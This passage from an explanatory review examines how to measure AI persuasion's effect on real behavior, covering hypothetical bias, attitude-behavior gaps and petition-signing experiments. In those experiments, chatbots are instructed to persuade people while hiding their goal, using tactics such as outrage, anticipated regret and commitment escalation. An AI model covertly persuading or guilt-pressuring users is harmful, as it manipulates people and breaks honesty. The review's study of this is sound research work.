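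Sharing rates were high in both the real and hypothetical versions, but the size of the bonus had a much stronger effect on sharing when the money was real. For people who hadn't seen their data on screen before deciding, each extra dollar raised real sharing by 24 percentage points and hypothetical sharing by 3.9. For those who had seen it, the figures were 22.2 and 2.9. The largest real bonus was only 50 cents, however. For people who hadn't seen their data, going from 5 to 50 cents raised sharing by about 11 points in the real version and 2 in the hypothetical one.

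This comparison is much weaker than it looks because Berke and colleagues included real choices in the hypothetical rates. They counted the people who had really shared without being offered a bonus, plus those who had refused but said they would share for a given amount. The similarity in sharing rates is therefore largely a result of how the hypothetical rates were calculated, and Berke and colleagues warn that only the slopes are meaningful.

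The slopes have problems too. In the group that saw neither a bonus nor its data, 76.5% shared, so only the 150 or so people who refused were asked the hypothetical questions. The question reminded them that nobody would collect their data whatever they answered, and some may have kept saying no to be consistent with their earlier refusal. A fair test would have asked a new, randomly chosen group what they would do for each bonus. The sixfold gap is too uncertain to use as an estimate of γ.

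The other experiment found that hypothetical choices were more sensitive to price than real ones. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, asked people in a laboratory whether they would buy each of 189 snacks at 25 cents and at 75 cents. For one group, the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out. Another group made the same choices hypothetically.

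People chose to buy 24% of the time with real stakes and 31% with hypothetical ones, averaged over two prices. The higher price reduced real purchases by 7.5 percentage points and hypothetical purchases by 15.9 points. Hypothetical choices therefore overstated purchases by 28% and the effect of price by more than 100%.

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people answering hypothetical questions naturally exaggerate how much relevant circumstances would affect them. If so, they might also exaggerate how much a persuasive conversation would affect their giving. But everyone in the snack experiment saw both prices, which draws attention to price. Participants in AI experiments normally complete either the persuasive conversation or the comparison task, so they have less opportunity to show that the conversation made a difference.

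Another reason to be cautious about applying either result to AI is that both experiments made the treatment hypothetical along with the stakes. Participants in the hypothetical versions did not receive the 50-cent bonus or pay the price. In an AI study, the chatbot conversation is real even if the donation that follows is hypothetical.

The snack experiment also tested remedies for hypothetical bias. A cheap-talk script increased the apparent price effect from 15.9 to 18.8 points. Asking how likely people were to buy, and counting only the most confident answers, reduced it to 12.9, which was still far above the real effect. Asking about the likely choices of other people of the same gender gave 9.1. This was closer to the real effect, but the answers were less closely related to real purchases, and Bernheim and colleagues think the improvement was accidental. A remedy that makes the measured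 level of giving more accurate won't necessarily make the measured effect of an AI more accurate.

### When only the scenario is hypothetical

Political scientists have found that hypothetical wording makes little difference to treatment effects. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three well-known survey experiments, with between 4,039 and 4,491 people in each. The experiments tested how support for an immigration policy changes when a politician from the other party endorses it, how support for a trade deal depends on which country gains, and how support for a nuclear strike depends on whether conventional weapons would work just as well.

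The researchers also randomly varied the introduction to each scenario. In the immigration experiment, they told some people that the situation was hypothetical and others that it was real. In the trade and nuclear experiments, they either told people the scenario was hypothetical or left them to infer it. None of these changes significantly altered the treatment effects.

These experiments suggest that telling participants a policy is fictional may not change the results of an AI experiment much. But the participants gave only opinions, with nothing at stake, so the results don't measure γ.

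Brutger and colleagues found that other details of the scenarios did matter. Endorsements from famous real politicians had stronger effects than those from obscure or invented ones. Longer, more detailed scenarios weakened the effects, apparently because people were less likely to remember the part the researchers had varied.

### How to measure the distortion

Researchers can measure γ directly with a 2×2 experiment that randomly assigns both the AI and the stakes. Half the participants talk to a persuasive AI and half to a neutral one. Within each half, some then decide about a real £1 bonus and others about an imaginary one. Researchers calculate γ by subtracting the persuasive AI's effect on decisions about the real bonus from its effect on decisions about the imaginary one.

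It would be best to tell participants about the stakes only after the conversation. Otherwise, those with real money to lose might argue harder or listen more carefully, so the conversations would differ between the real and hypothetical groups.

Comparing separate studies is much less reliable, because an AI experiment with real donations may also differ from one with imaginary donations in its model, charity and participants. Fitzgerald makes the same objection to a meta-analysis that compared anchoring effects in studies with and without real stakes. Economists are more likely than psychologists to pay participants according to their choices, and tend to recruit different students.

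The drawback of the 2×2 design is that it needs many participants. Suppose N participants are split into four equal groups, and donations have a standard deviation of σ in each group. Each group's average then has a variance of 4σ²/N. Calculating γ involves adding and subtracting the four averages, so its variance is 16σ²/N. The main effect of the AI, averaged over both kinds of stakes, is the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample. Each half's average has a variance of 2σ²/N, so the main effect has a variance of 4σ²/N.

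The variance of γ is therefore four times as large, and its standard error is twice as large. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 40p, the standard error is about 2.5p for the main effect and 5.1p for γ. Reducing the standard error of γ to 2.5p takes 4,000 people. The standard error also doubles in Fitzgerald's re-analyses of the dictator game and the yogurt experiment.

Even that assumes γ is as large as the main effect. If γ is half as large, researchers need 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably as the main effect. Fitzgerald's figure of eight times is right if the comparison is with the effect of the AI under real stakes alone, because only half the participants contribute to that estimate.

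The required samples are large but feasible. If donations have a standard deviation of 40p, researchers need about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting an AI's effect of 10p on the average donation. They need about 8,000 for the same chance of detecting a γ of 5p, though only half of those people would need real bonuses.

The answer would apply only to similar experiments. Fitzgerald points out that different treatments probably have different values of γ for the same outcome. A chatbot that makes people feel guilty might lead them to make many promises they wouldn't keep, while one that explains what a charity does might not.

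### The closest AI experiments

No published experiment on AI persuasion appears to have randomly assigned people to real or hypothetical stakes, so nobody knows the value of γ for a persuasive chatbot. Two experiments come close to this design in different ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the size of the study bonus, so their study can show whether the AI's effect on giving depends on the amount at stake. But even the smallest bonus, 50p, was real money that participants could keep, so the study can't show what the effect would be with hypothetical money.

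Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a larger prize in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered 423 people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide in advance how much of the money they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before making a final decision, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision and told everyone that the study involved no deception.

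People planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since the confidence interval for AI advice compared with no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. The AI was given a description of the decision and told to stay on the subject, so it wasn't trying to raise money.

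Participants rated the AI much higher than the human advisers on trustworthiness and on how convincing its advice was. If Maier and colleagues had recorded only these ratings, the AI would have looked much more influential. But the ratings aren't hypothetical donations, so we can't work out γ by comparing them with real giving.

The experiment included something like a hypothetical choice, since people in the two advice groups named a non-binding amount before the conversation and a binding one afterwards. The change between the two amounts therefore combines the effect of the advice with the effect of the stakes. Having another group of participants make the final decision about an imaginary £97 would have separated these effects.

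### Predicting real choices from hypothetical answers

If hypothetical answers are wrong in a consistent way, researchers may be able to correct them. The method of Bernheim and colleagues is based on this idea and uses hypothetical answers to predict what people would do. For each product, it needs hypothetical answers under both conditions but real choices under only one.

Bernheim and colleagues tested it on the snacks, where they knew the real effect of the higher price. They pretended that a shop had sold each snack at only one price, with the more popular snacks more likely to have the higher one. Comparing sales of expensive and cheap snacks then gives a price effect of −2.5 percentage points, which misses much of the real effect because the expensive snacks also tended to be more popular.

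The method works in two steps:

1. Across all the snacks, estimate how real purchases rise with hypothetical purchases at the price the shop charged.
2. Use that relationship to convert the hypothetical effect of the price change into a real one.

The hypothetical price effect was −15.9 points, about twice the true effect of −7.5. The method's estimate was −7.9, and versions that combined several kinds of hypothetical question gave estimates between −7.1 and −8.1.

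The method can also estimate the effect of a condition that nobody has tried with real stakes. When Bernheim and colleagues used real choices at only one price, the basic version estimated the price effect at −8.2 points with the high price and −8.4 with the low price. But another version, based on how much people said they would pay, estimated −14.7 when it used only low-price purchases. Many snacks had weak hypothetical demand at the high price, but few had demand that weak at the low price, so this version had to extrapolate beyond its data.

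A second test used a website where people lend small sums to borrowers. Bernheim and colleagues wanted to know whether loans attracted money faster when a sponsor matched contributions. They asked 833 people recruited online to assess loan profiles with and without matching, and compared the resulting predictions with an experiment on the website. They report that the predictions were close to the effect measured in the experiment.

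Researchers could collect real donations to many charities without any AI involved. They could then ask people how much they would hypothetically give to the same charities, with and without a persuasive chatbot conversation, and use the real donations to convert the difference into a prediction about real giving. This would suit studies where it is acceptable to test a conversation but not to let people lose money because of it.

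The method would work only if the relationship between hypothetical and real donations were the same with and without the AI. That condition is less strict than requiring γ to be zero. If people always promise twice what they give, the method halves the hypothetical effect and correctly estimates the real one. But if the chatbot makes people promise an extra 20p that they would never really give, the method halves that too and predicts a 10p rise in real donations when there is none. Detecting that error requires real donations from people who have talked to the AI.

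## The gap between attitudes, intentions and actions

Someone can rate a school-meals charity 90 out of 100 and then keep the whole of a £1 bonus instead of donating any of it. Psychologists call this mismatch between an opinion and an act the attitude–behavior gap. If the person says they will donate and never does, it is an intention–behavior gap. Hypothetical bias, by contrast, is the difference between what people choose when a decision has real consequences and what they choose when the same decision is hypothetical.

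Hypothetical bias and the gap between attitudes and actions can each occur without the other. Suppose Anna rates the charity 90 and gives nothing, whether the £1 is imaginary or real. She predicted her own behavior accurately, so there is no hypothetical bias, but her high opinion didn't lead to a gift. Ben rates the charity 10, says he would give 50p of an imaginary £1, and gives nothing when the money is real. His answer shows hypothetical bias, but his low opinion matches what he did. Using real money would correct the overestimate of Ben's giving, but it wouldn't help a researcher who took Anna's rating as a sign that she would give.

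### From LaPiere to the compatibility principle

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, but only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

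This famous example is unusual because people behaved better than they said they would. The comparison is also loose, since the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and the letter asked about a whole ethnic group, while the clerk dealt with two particular guests. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later readers misunderstood LaPiere, who thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. On their reading, LaPiere had found a gap between people's true attitudes and their answers to a questionnaire.

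In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies that had measured both attitudes and actions. The correlations between the two were rarely above .30 and often close to zero, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many psychologists began to doubt that attitudes guided behavior at all.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that researchers had often compared a general attitude with a specific act. Their compatibility principle holds that an attitude predicts an act best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed this clearly in a 1979 study. Women's attitudes to birth control correlated only .08 with whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. The correlation was .32 for attitudes to the pill itself and .57 for attitudes to using it during those two years.

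By this principle, "How strongly do you support school meals?" is a poor question for predicting whether someone will give 50p of a bonus to a particular charity this afternoon. "How good or bad would it be for you to give 50p to this charity today?" should predict this better. But an attitude question this specific is almost a question about intention, and the answer is weaker evidence of what the person thinks of the cause.

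### What the correlations mean

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes or intentions first and behavior later. The average correlation with behavior was .30 for attitudes (426 studies) and .42 for intentions (465 studies). An older review by Paschal Sheeran, which McDermott (2016) cites, found a correlation of .53 for intentions.

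Attitudes account for 9% of the variation in behavior, and intentions for between 18% and 28%, based on squaring their correlations with behavior. If intentions and behavior are both normally distributed, a correlation of .42 means that about 64 out of 100 people with above-average intentions also show above-average behavior, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

Much of this predictive power comes from people repeating their past behavior. When researchers adjusted for past behavior, the correlations fell to .14 for attitudes and .22 for intentions. Conner and Norman note that this may overcorrect, because studies usually measure past and future behavior in the same way, which makes the two look more alike.

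Even a high correlation between intention and action wouldn't show that changing someone's intention changes what they do. Suppose 50 of 100 people give to charity every month. 45 of the donors say they intend to give next month, and so do 10 of the non-donors. All 50 donors then give as usual, whatever they said, and nobody else does. Intention predicts giving well, since 45 of the 55 people who intended to give did so, compared with 5 of the 45 who didn't intend to.

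Now suppose a chatbot persuades another 20 non-donors to say they intend to give, and none of them does. Intentions have risen by 20 percentage points and donations haven't changed. Intention still predicts giving, because 60% of those who intend to give do so, compared with 20% of everyone else. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, make the same point about correlational studies in general. Only an experiment can show how much behavior changes when something changes people's intentions.

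### Experiments that changed intentions

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, significantly changed their intentions, and then measured their behavior. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. With effects of these sizes, the average treated person would rank above about 75% of the comparison group in strength of intention and about 64% in behavior.

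Changing intentions usually goes along with a smaller change in behavior. Conner and Norman describe two later reviews with the same pattern. McDermott's review of 25 experiments on exercise and diet found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behavior. Ryan Rhodes and Lionel Dickau found smaller changes in 11 experiments on exercise, 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behavior. Changes in attitudes don't seem to come with less behavior change than changes in intentions do. In 87 experiments that changed attitudes, the average change was 0.47 in attitudes and 0.38 in behavior.

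These averages have two problems, which work in opposite directions. One is that Webb and Sheeran kept only experiments with a significant change in intentions. That tends to select experiments in which chance exaggerated the change, so the true drop from intention to behavior may be smaller than it looks.

But some of the change in behavior probably had nothing to do with intentions. In 15 other experiments, the treatments barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behavior by 0.20. If the 47 successful treatments would also have changed behavior by 0.20 with that same small effect on intentions, the additional 0.59 change in intentions produced only a 0.16 change in behavior. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

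Dividing 0.36 by 0.66 does not show that 55% of the people who are talked into an intention will act on it. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) gives a range of 0.33 to 0.55 for the rate at which new intentions turn into actions. Those two figures are the ratios of effect sizes from Rhodes and Dickau's review and Webb and Sheeran's, respectively.

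But the ratio of two effects measured in standard deviations isn't a share of people. Suppose half of the comparison group intends to donate and a tenth of it does. The standard deviations are then 50 and 30 percentage points. A d of 0.66 means that roughly 33 more people in every hundred intend to donate, and a d of 0.36 means that roughly 11 more donate, so only about a third of the new intentions would have led to a donation.

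The size of the drop also depends on the behavior and when it is measured. Webb and Sheeran found that changed intentions had more effect on behavior when people had more control over it, when habit played less of a part, and when researchers followed people for less than about 12 weeks. The drop should therefore be smaller in AI experiments, where people typically get the chance to act within minutes and habit plays little part. However, most of the evidence on intentions is about health, where people decide for themselves whether to exercise or eat better and have not just spent several minutes being asked for money.

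### One attitude, different costs

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that much of the apparent inconsistency between words and deeds is an illusion. Turning away a polite Chinese couple at the front desk was more awkward than refusing Chinese guests by letter, so a moderately prejudiced manager might do only the latter. A manager who turned the couple away in person and then wrote back that they were welcome would be truly inconsistent.

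*The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* (Kaiser and Wilson, 2019) develops this into a general theory that treats opinions and actions as expressions of one underlying attitude. Each expression has some difficulty, since it may take money, time or effort or draw social disapproval, and people with stronger attitudes accept more difficulty. An environmentalist might tick a box on a survey, recycle paper, cycle to work and, with enough conviction, give up owning a car.

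Campbell assumed a strict ladder, on which anyone who does something difficult also does everything easier. Kaiser and Wilson use the Rasch model, which replaces this certainty with a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability that a person performs an act, θ is the strength of their attitude and δ is the difficulty of the act. In this example, which uses invented difficulty values, a chatbot raises a person's attitude from 0 to 1.

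| Act | Cost (δ) | Probability before | Probability after | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing that the charity does good | −2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| Signing its petition | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Giving it £1 | 2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

The attitude is the same in every row, even though an 88% chance of praising the charity and a 12% chance of giving it £1 look like a large attitude–behavior gap. The same change in attitude also affects the three acts differently, and it affects the petition most because the person was about as likely to sign as not. If an experiment found that a chatbot raised signatures by 23 points and donations by 15, this alone wouldn't show that the chatbot was better at getting signatures, because the model produces both increases by multiplying the odds of all three acts by the same 2.7.

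Psychologists disagree about how the difficulty of an act affects the link between attitudes and behavior. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship* (Kaiser and Schultz, 2009) compares three proposals: the link gets steadily stronger as acts get harder, it gets steadily weaker, or it follows a curve that peaks at moderate difficulty. The Rasch model fits most naturally with the curve, because attitudes can't predict much about an act that nearly everyone or nearly nobody does.

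To find out whether signing and donating belong on one scale of difficulty, researchers would have to offer both to the same people. Suppose 70 out of 100 sign and 20 donate. If nearly all the donors also signed, the results fit the model. If half the donors refused to sign, the results don't fit, because too many people did the supposedly harder thing and not the easier one. This could well happen, since signing means giving up some privacy and donating costs money. A well-paid person who hates giving out an email address might find it easier to donate, but the model requires the order of difficulty to be roughly the same for everyone.

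Signatures can also rise without attitudes becoming stronger. If a chatbot mentions that signing takes ten seconds, people may expect it to take less effort but keep the same opinion of the cause. This matters for the AI petition experiments, which recorded both attitudes and signatures.

Campbell recognized another difficulty with the theory. If researchers infer people's attitudes from their actions, they can't use those attitudes to explain the same actions. Kaiser and Wilson avoid this by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and testing it on another. Using survey data from the 1984 US presidential election, they combined 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale into a single scale. Knowing where people fell on this scale raised the chance of correctly classifying them as Reagan or Mondale voters from 58% to 87%.

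That match is much closer than most attitude research finds, but the analysis barely tests the part of the theory about how hard an action is. Voting for Reagan was no harder than voting for Mondale, and the analysis covered only people who reported voting for one of the two, so it left out anyone who meant to vote but stayed at home. Ajzen and Fishbein would also have expected a close match, because the opinions and the votes concerned the same two men.

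Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, propose that ignoring costs may be one source of the attitude–behavior gap. If so, a low donation rate alongside high approval is weak evidence of insincerity, because some of the difference reflects the cost of donating.

### Choosing between two messages

Attitudes and intentions may predict which of two messages will change behavior more, even if they are a poor guide to how much people will do. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, examined 317 studies that compared two versions of a message, such as one about the benefits of acting and one about the losses from not acting. According to Tappin and Hewitt's summary, the version with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behavior in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and the version with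 the larger effect on intentions did so in 102 of 109 (94%).

Tappin and Hewitt calculate that agreement of 82% implies a correlation of about .85 between a message's effect on attitudes and its effect on behavior. For intentions, where agreement was 94%, the same calculation gives about .98. Both correlations may be too high. If the same participants supply both measures, a group that happens to contain more generous people will score higher on both, so the measures will tend to agree about which message won even when the messages are equally good. With the average correlation of .42 between intentions and behavior, this would produce agreement in about 64% of comparisons rather than 50%, which is still far below 94%.

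O'Keefe's result is therefore good evidence for using intentions to choose between two chatbots. It doesn't show how much either one changes behavior, or whether either does better than no chatbot. It also covers only differences between kinds of measure within a study, and a message may work differently outside the survey.

Tappin and Hewitt found only one public-health study that had tested the same messages in a survey and in real life. It compared four text messages encouraging people to book a COVID-19 vaccination. In the survey, the versions with a video did better. In real life, among people due a vaccination, the video didn't help, but telling them that a dose was already theirs did. The version with both features did best in the survey and nearly best in real life, so a health service relying on the survey would still have chosen well. That could easily be luck, since there were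 only four messages and the estimates were imprecise. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for the correlation between effects in surveys and in real campaigns is .5. If that is right, the better of two messages in a survey would also be the better one in practice about two-thirds of the time.

### When beliefs and actions move apart

The largest study to directly compare effects on opinions and actions is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. For example, some participants read about recent disasters in their region, and others wrote a letter for a child to read in 2055. The comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

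The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share a climate message on social media. Finally, participants could earn the planting of one real tree for each page of a tedious task they completed, up to eight pages. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

On 100-point scales, the best intervention for belief raised it by 2.3 points, and the best one for policy support raised it by 2.6. Frightening information about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share the message by 12.1 percentage points. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several, including the frightening information, reduced it.

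Within every group, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, but writing the letter, which raised support more than any other intervention, appeared to reduce planting. A researcher with only the correlations might have expected raising support to increase planting.

A ceiling effect may be part of the explanation, since 53% of the comparison group completed all eight pages, but it can't explain why planting fell.

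Time is a more likely reason. The interventions that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, and participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long people spent on the intervention, five of the 11 appeared to increase planting. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people took, and people who read slowly and carefully may also be more willing to search through pages of numbers.

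These results fit the Campbell paradigm only if planting became harder. Otherwise, a slightly stronger attitude should produce slightly more planting. If people were tired after a long intervention, each page of numbers would have felt like more effort, which could outweigh a small gain in concern about the climate.

AI experiments could have the same problem. If a persuasive conversation takes seven minutes and the comparison task takes two, people who had the conversation may have less patience for an effortful task afterwards, whatever they now think of the cause. Donating part of a bonus takes seconds, and Vlasceanu and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to donations.

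## Attitudes and petition signing after talking to an AI

The climate intervention that increased people's policy support the most appeared to make them plant fewer trees. Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether a conversation with an AI also affects opinions and actions differently. In two experiments, they measured how much a chatbot changed people's support for a real petition and whether those people then signed it.

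The first experiment ran in September 2025 with 8,000 people and the second in March 2026 with 9,950. These 17,950 responses came from 14,779 people, so roughly 3,200 people, nearly a third of the second sample, must have taken part in both. These repeat participants had already read a debriefing about the first experiment, and some may have seen the same petition twice, because the second experiment reused six of the original eight. Random assignment should spread them evenly across conditions, but they may have been harder to persuade than newcomers.

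### From conversation to signature

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight petitions run by British campaigning organizations. The topics included the voting system, facial recognition, child poverty, the treatment of mother pigs and the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it, talked to an AI, and then gave both ratings again.

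About a fifth of the participants had a neutral conversation about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. The others talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign the petition without revealing this goal. Participants then saw a form where they could sign by entering a name and email address, which went to the petition website. The researchers didn't store these details. A few people may have entered false ones, but for everyone else who signed, signing had a real consequence.

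The experiments also recorded several other outcomes.

| Outcome | Experiment | What the participant gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for the petition, from 1 to 7 | Both | Nothing |
| Support for the organization, from 1 to 7 | Both | Nothing |
| Signing the petition | Both | Name and email address |
| Donating part of the study bonus | First | Up to 50p, £1, £2 or £4 |
| Clicking repeatedly to earn the organization 3p a click, up to £3 | First | Time and effort |
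| Leaving the money raised with the organization or moving it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator | First | Nothing |
| Directing 25p to the organization, to GiveWell or to neither | Second | Nothing |

Unlike a donation, the choices involving GiveWell measure only which use of the money people prefer, because someone who moves money from Save the Children to GiveWell gains nothing personally.

### Effects on signing and giving

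The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The samples were large, so the margin of error on each figure is at most about three points.

The second experiment's extra seven points can't be credited to its better strategies, because it also used newer models and two different petitions, and many of its participants had taken part before.

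These effects also reflect more than the AI's arguments. People in the comparison group rated the petition, talked about a topic such as recycling, and then saw the form. People in the persuasion group had just spent several minutes discussing the petition with an AI that was trying to get them to sign. Some of them may have signed because the AI had asked, or because refusing felt awkward. Comparing the persuasive AI with one that gave a balanced description of the petition and then asked for a signature would show how much the persuasion itself added.

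The conversations in the first experiment raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 4.9 percentage points. If the effect was the same for every bonus, that is about 2p of a 50p bonus or 20p of a £4 one.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the bonus so that their result wouldn't depend on one particular sum. Their main analysis let the average donation differ between bonus sizes but estimated a single AI effect for all of them. The experiment was also too small to measure well whether that effect shrinks as the stakes rise. Each bonus size was given to about 2,000 people, including about 400 in the comparison group. If the share donated had a standard deviation of 35 points, the AI's effect would have to differ by about 5.4 points between two bonus sizes to be statistically significant, which is more than the overall effect of 4.9 points.

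The clicking result was fragile, so it is weak evidence about whether the AI made people work harder for a cause. Reaching the £3 maximum took 100 clicks, which is tedious but quick. In a task like this, most people can easily end up either skipping it or finishing it, which leaves few whose effort a conversation could change by a moderate amount.

### Which conversations worked best

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each:

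- **Emotional activation:** vivid descriptions meant to arouse empathy and moral outrage.
- **Implementation intentions:** a concrete plan for when, where and how to sign.
- **Identity labeling:** telling participants that they are the kind of person who acts on their values.
- **Commitment escalation:** moving from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge.
- **Anticipated regret:** asking participants to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
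- **Issue information:** facts and expert findings about the problem.
- **Impact information:** evidence of what an individual action achieves.
- **Combined:** any mixture of the other seven.

Like earlier research, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changes political opinions most when it supplies a lot of information. Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign the petition, although the differences in signing were small.

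With 1,000 people per strategy, each signing rate has a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points. Even if all eight strategies were equally good, chance would typically separate the highest and lowest rates by about four points. If the order were random, the best strategy for changing attitudes would have a one-in-eight chance of being the worst for getting signatures.

Conversations that tried to arouse outrage or regret got about as many signatures as those that explained a policy, though the emotional ones seem more likely to bypass someone's judgment. Signature counts, like donation figures, therefore can't be used to tell which conversations were manipulative. The eight strategies also can't be used to cleanly compare manipulation with honest persuasion, because the AI had instructions to hide its purpose in all of them, including the two based on information. Because of that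 hidden purpose, even an accurate list of facts might count under definitions that treat manipulation as trickery.

### The missing correlation

Hackenburg and colleagues' main finding is that conversations with larger effects on attitudes didn't have noticeably larger effects on signing. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was .05 across 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt. In the second, the correlation across the eight strategies was .18. The first analysis was exploratory, but they had committed to the second in advance.

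They conclude that findings about attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior, so they could seriously misrepresent what AI can get people to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later cites the experiments as showing that effects on attitudes and effects on behavior can be uncorrelated.

The correlations are too imprecise to establish that. Thousands of people took part, but each condition supplies only one pair of effects, so the first correlation is based on 15 pairs and the second on eight. A rough 95% confidence interval is −.47 to .55 for the first and −.60 to .79 for the second. Combining the two gives a correlation of about .09, with an interval from −.37 to .51. These intervals may be too narrow, because each model appears in three of the 15 conditions, so the conditions aren't independent.

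The results are therefore compatible with no relation, a moderate positive one or a moderate negative one. Estimating a correlation near zero to within .2 in either direction would take about 100 conditions, or 100,000 people at 1,000 per condition.

Measurement error also makes the correlations look weaker than they are. In the first experiment, each condition had roughly 430 people, so each signing rate had a standard error of up to about 2.4 percentage points. If the true effects on signing varied between conditions with a standard deviation of 2 points, more than half of the variation in the measured effects would be noise. A true correlation of .85 would then appear, on average, as about .54, even if the effects on attitudes were measured perfectly. Some error makes the correlations look stronger instead, because the same people supplied both the ratings and the signatures.

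Tappin and Hewitt inferred a true correlation of .85 from O'Keefe's review, in which usually the message that changed attitudes more also changed behavior more. The first interval excludes .85, but accounting for measurement error makes the petition experiments much weaker evidence against that value. The experiments still give a reason to doubt that O'Keefe's result, which comes from comparing written and other prepared messages, will hold equally well for conversations with AI.

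Attitudes and signing may still be related in general despite the low correlation between conditions, since the persuasive conversations raised both on average. Adding the neutral conversation to the eight strategies as a ninth point, with no effect on either outcome, would probably make the correlation strongly positive. Attitudes could therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a chatbot influences signing at all, even if they are a poor guide to which of several similar chatbots influences it most. In the later contest with professional fundraisers, where the persuaders differed much more, AI both changed attitudes more and raised more in real donations.

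Someone who chose among these eight strategies based on attitudes would have picked the worst one for getting signatures. But the strategies differed so little that this choice would have lost few signatures.

### Mobilizing supporters and changing minds

Talking to the AI affected attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and affected signing mainly among those who did. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as prior supporters if they rated the petition above 5 out of 7 before the conversation.

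Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since supporters had already rated the petition 6 or 7. Someone who starts at 2 can raise their rating much more, but may still be unlikely to sign.

The Rasch model, which treats opinions and actions as expressions of one underlying attitude, predicts this pattern for signing. Suppose a supporter has a 40% chance of signing and an opponent has a 5% chance, and the chatbot shifts both attitudes toward support by the same amount, multiplying the odds of signing by 2.7. The supporter's chance rises 24 points to 64%, while the opponent's rises 7 points to about 12%. A chatbot can therefore get most of its added signatures from supporters even if it doesn't shift their attitudes more than opponents'.

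That doesn't explain why the correlation between conditions was so low. If some conversations simply strengthened everyone's attitude more than others did, those conversations would do better on both outcomes. The correlation could be low if some conversations were better at changing minds and others at getting supporters to act. The following invented example has two chatbots and equal numbers of supporters and non-supporters.

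| Chatbot | Change in rating: non-supporters, supporters | Average | Change in signing: non-supporters, supporters | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains the issue | +1.0, +0.1 | +0.55 | +4, +16 points | +10 points |
| Urges people to act | +0.4, +0.1 | +0.25 | +4, +28 points | +16 points |

The first chatbot has more than twice the effect on attitudes, but the second gets more signatures. Both measures are accurate, but the average rating mostly reflects the chatbots' effect on non-supporters, while the number of signatures mostly reflects their effect on supporters.

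Hackenburg and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test this explanation by calculating the correlations separately for supporters and non-supporters. But splitting the sample would make the estimates even noisier.

The distinction also matters when judging whether a rise in signatures reflects manipulation. Many of the additional signers already agreed with the petition, and the AI got them to act on their views. This is usually less worrying than talking someone into signing a petition they oppose, but it can still be manipulation. A supporter may have a good reason not to sign, such as not wanting campaign emails, and a chatbot might use guilt to overcome it. Neither the signature nor the earlier rating would reveal this. Researchers could ask people a week later whether they were glad they had signed.

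### Real signatures and hypothetical ones

The petition experiments compare real signatures with ratings but not with hypothetical signatures, so they can't show whether asking "Would you sign this petition?" would have given the wrong answer about the AI's effect. That question should be a better guide than a rating of support, given the compatibility principle and O'Keefe's finding of a closer match with behavior for intentions than for attitudes.

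The commitment escalation strategy comes closest to providing this comparison, because the AI asks participants to say they will sign before they see the form. Matching these pledges with completed forms would show how often people followed through, but not whether they would have signed without pledging, since pledging may itself lead people to sign.

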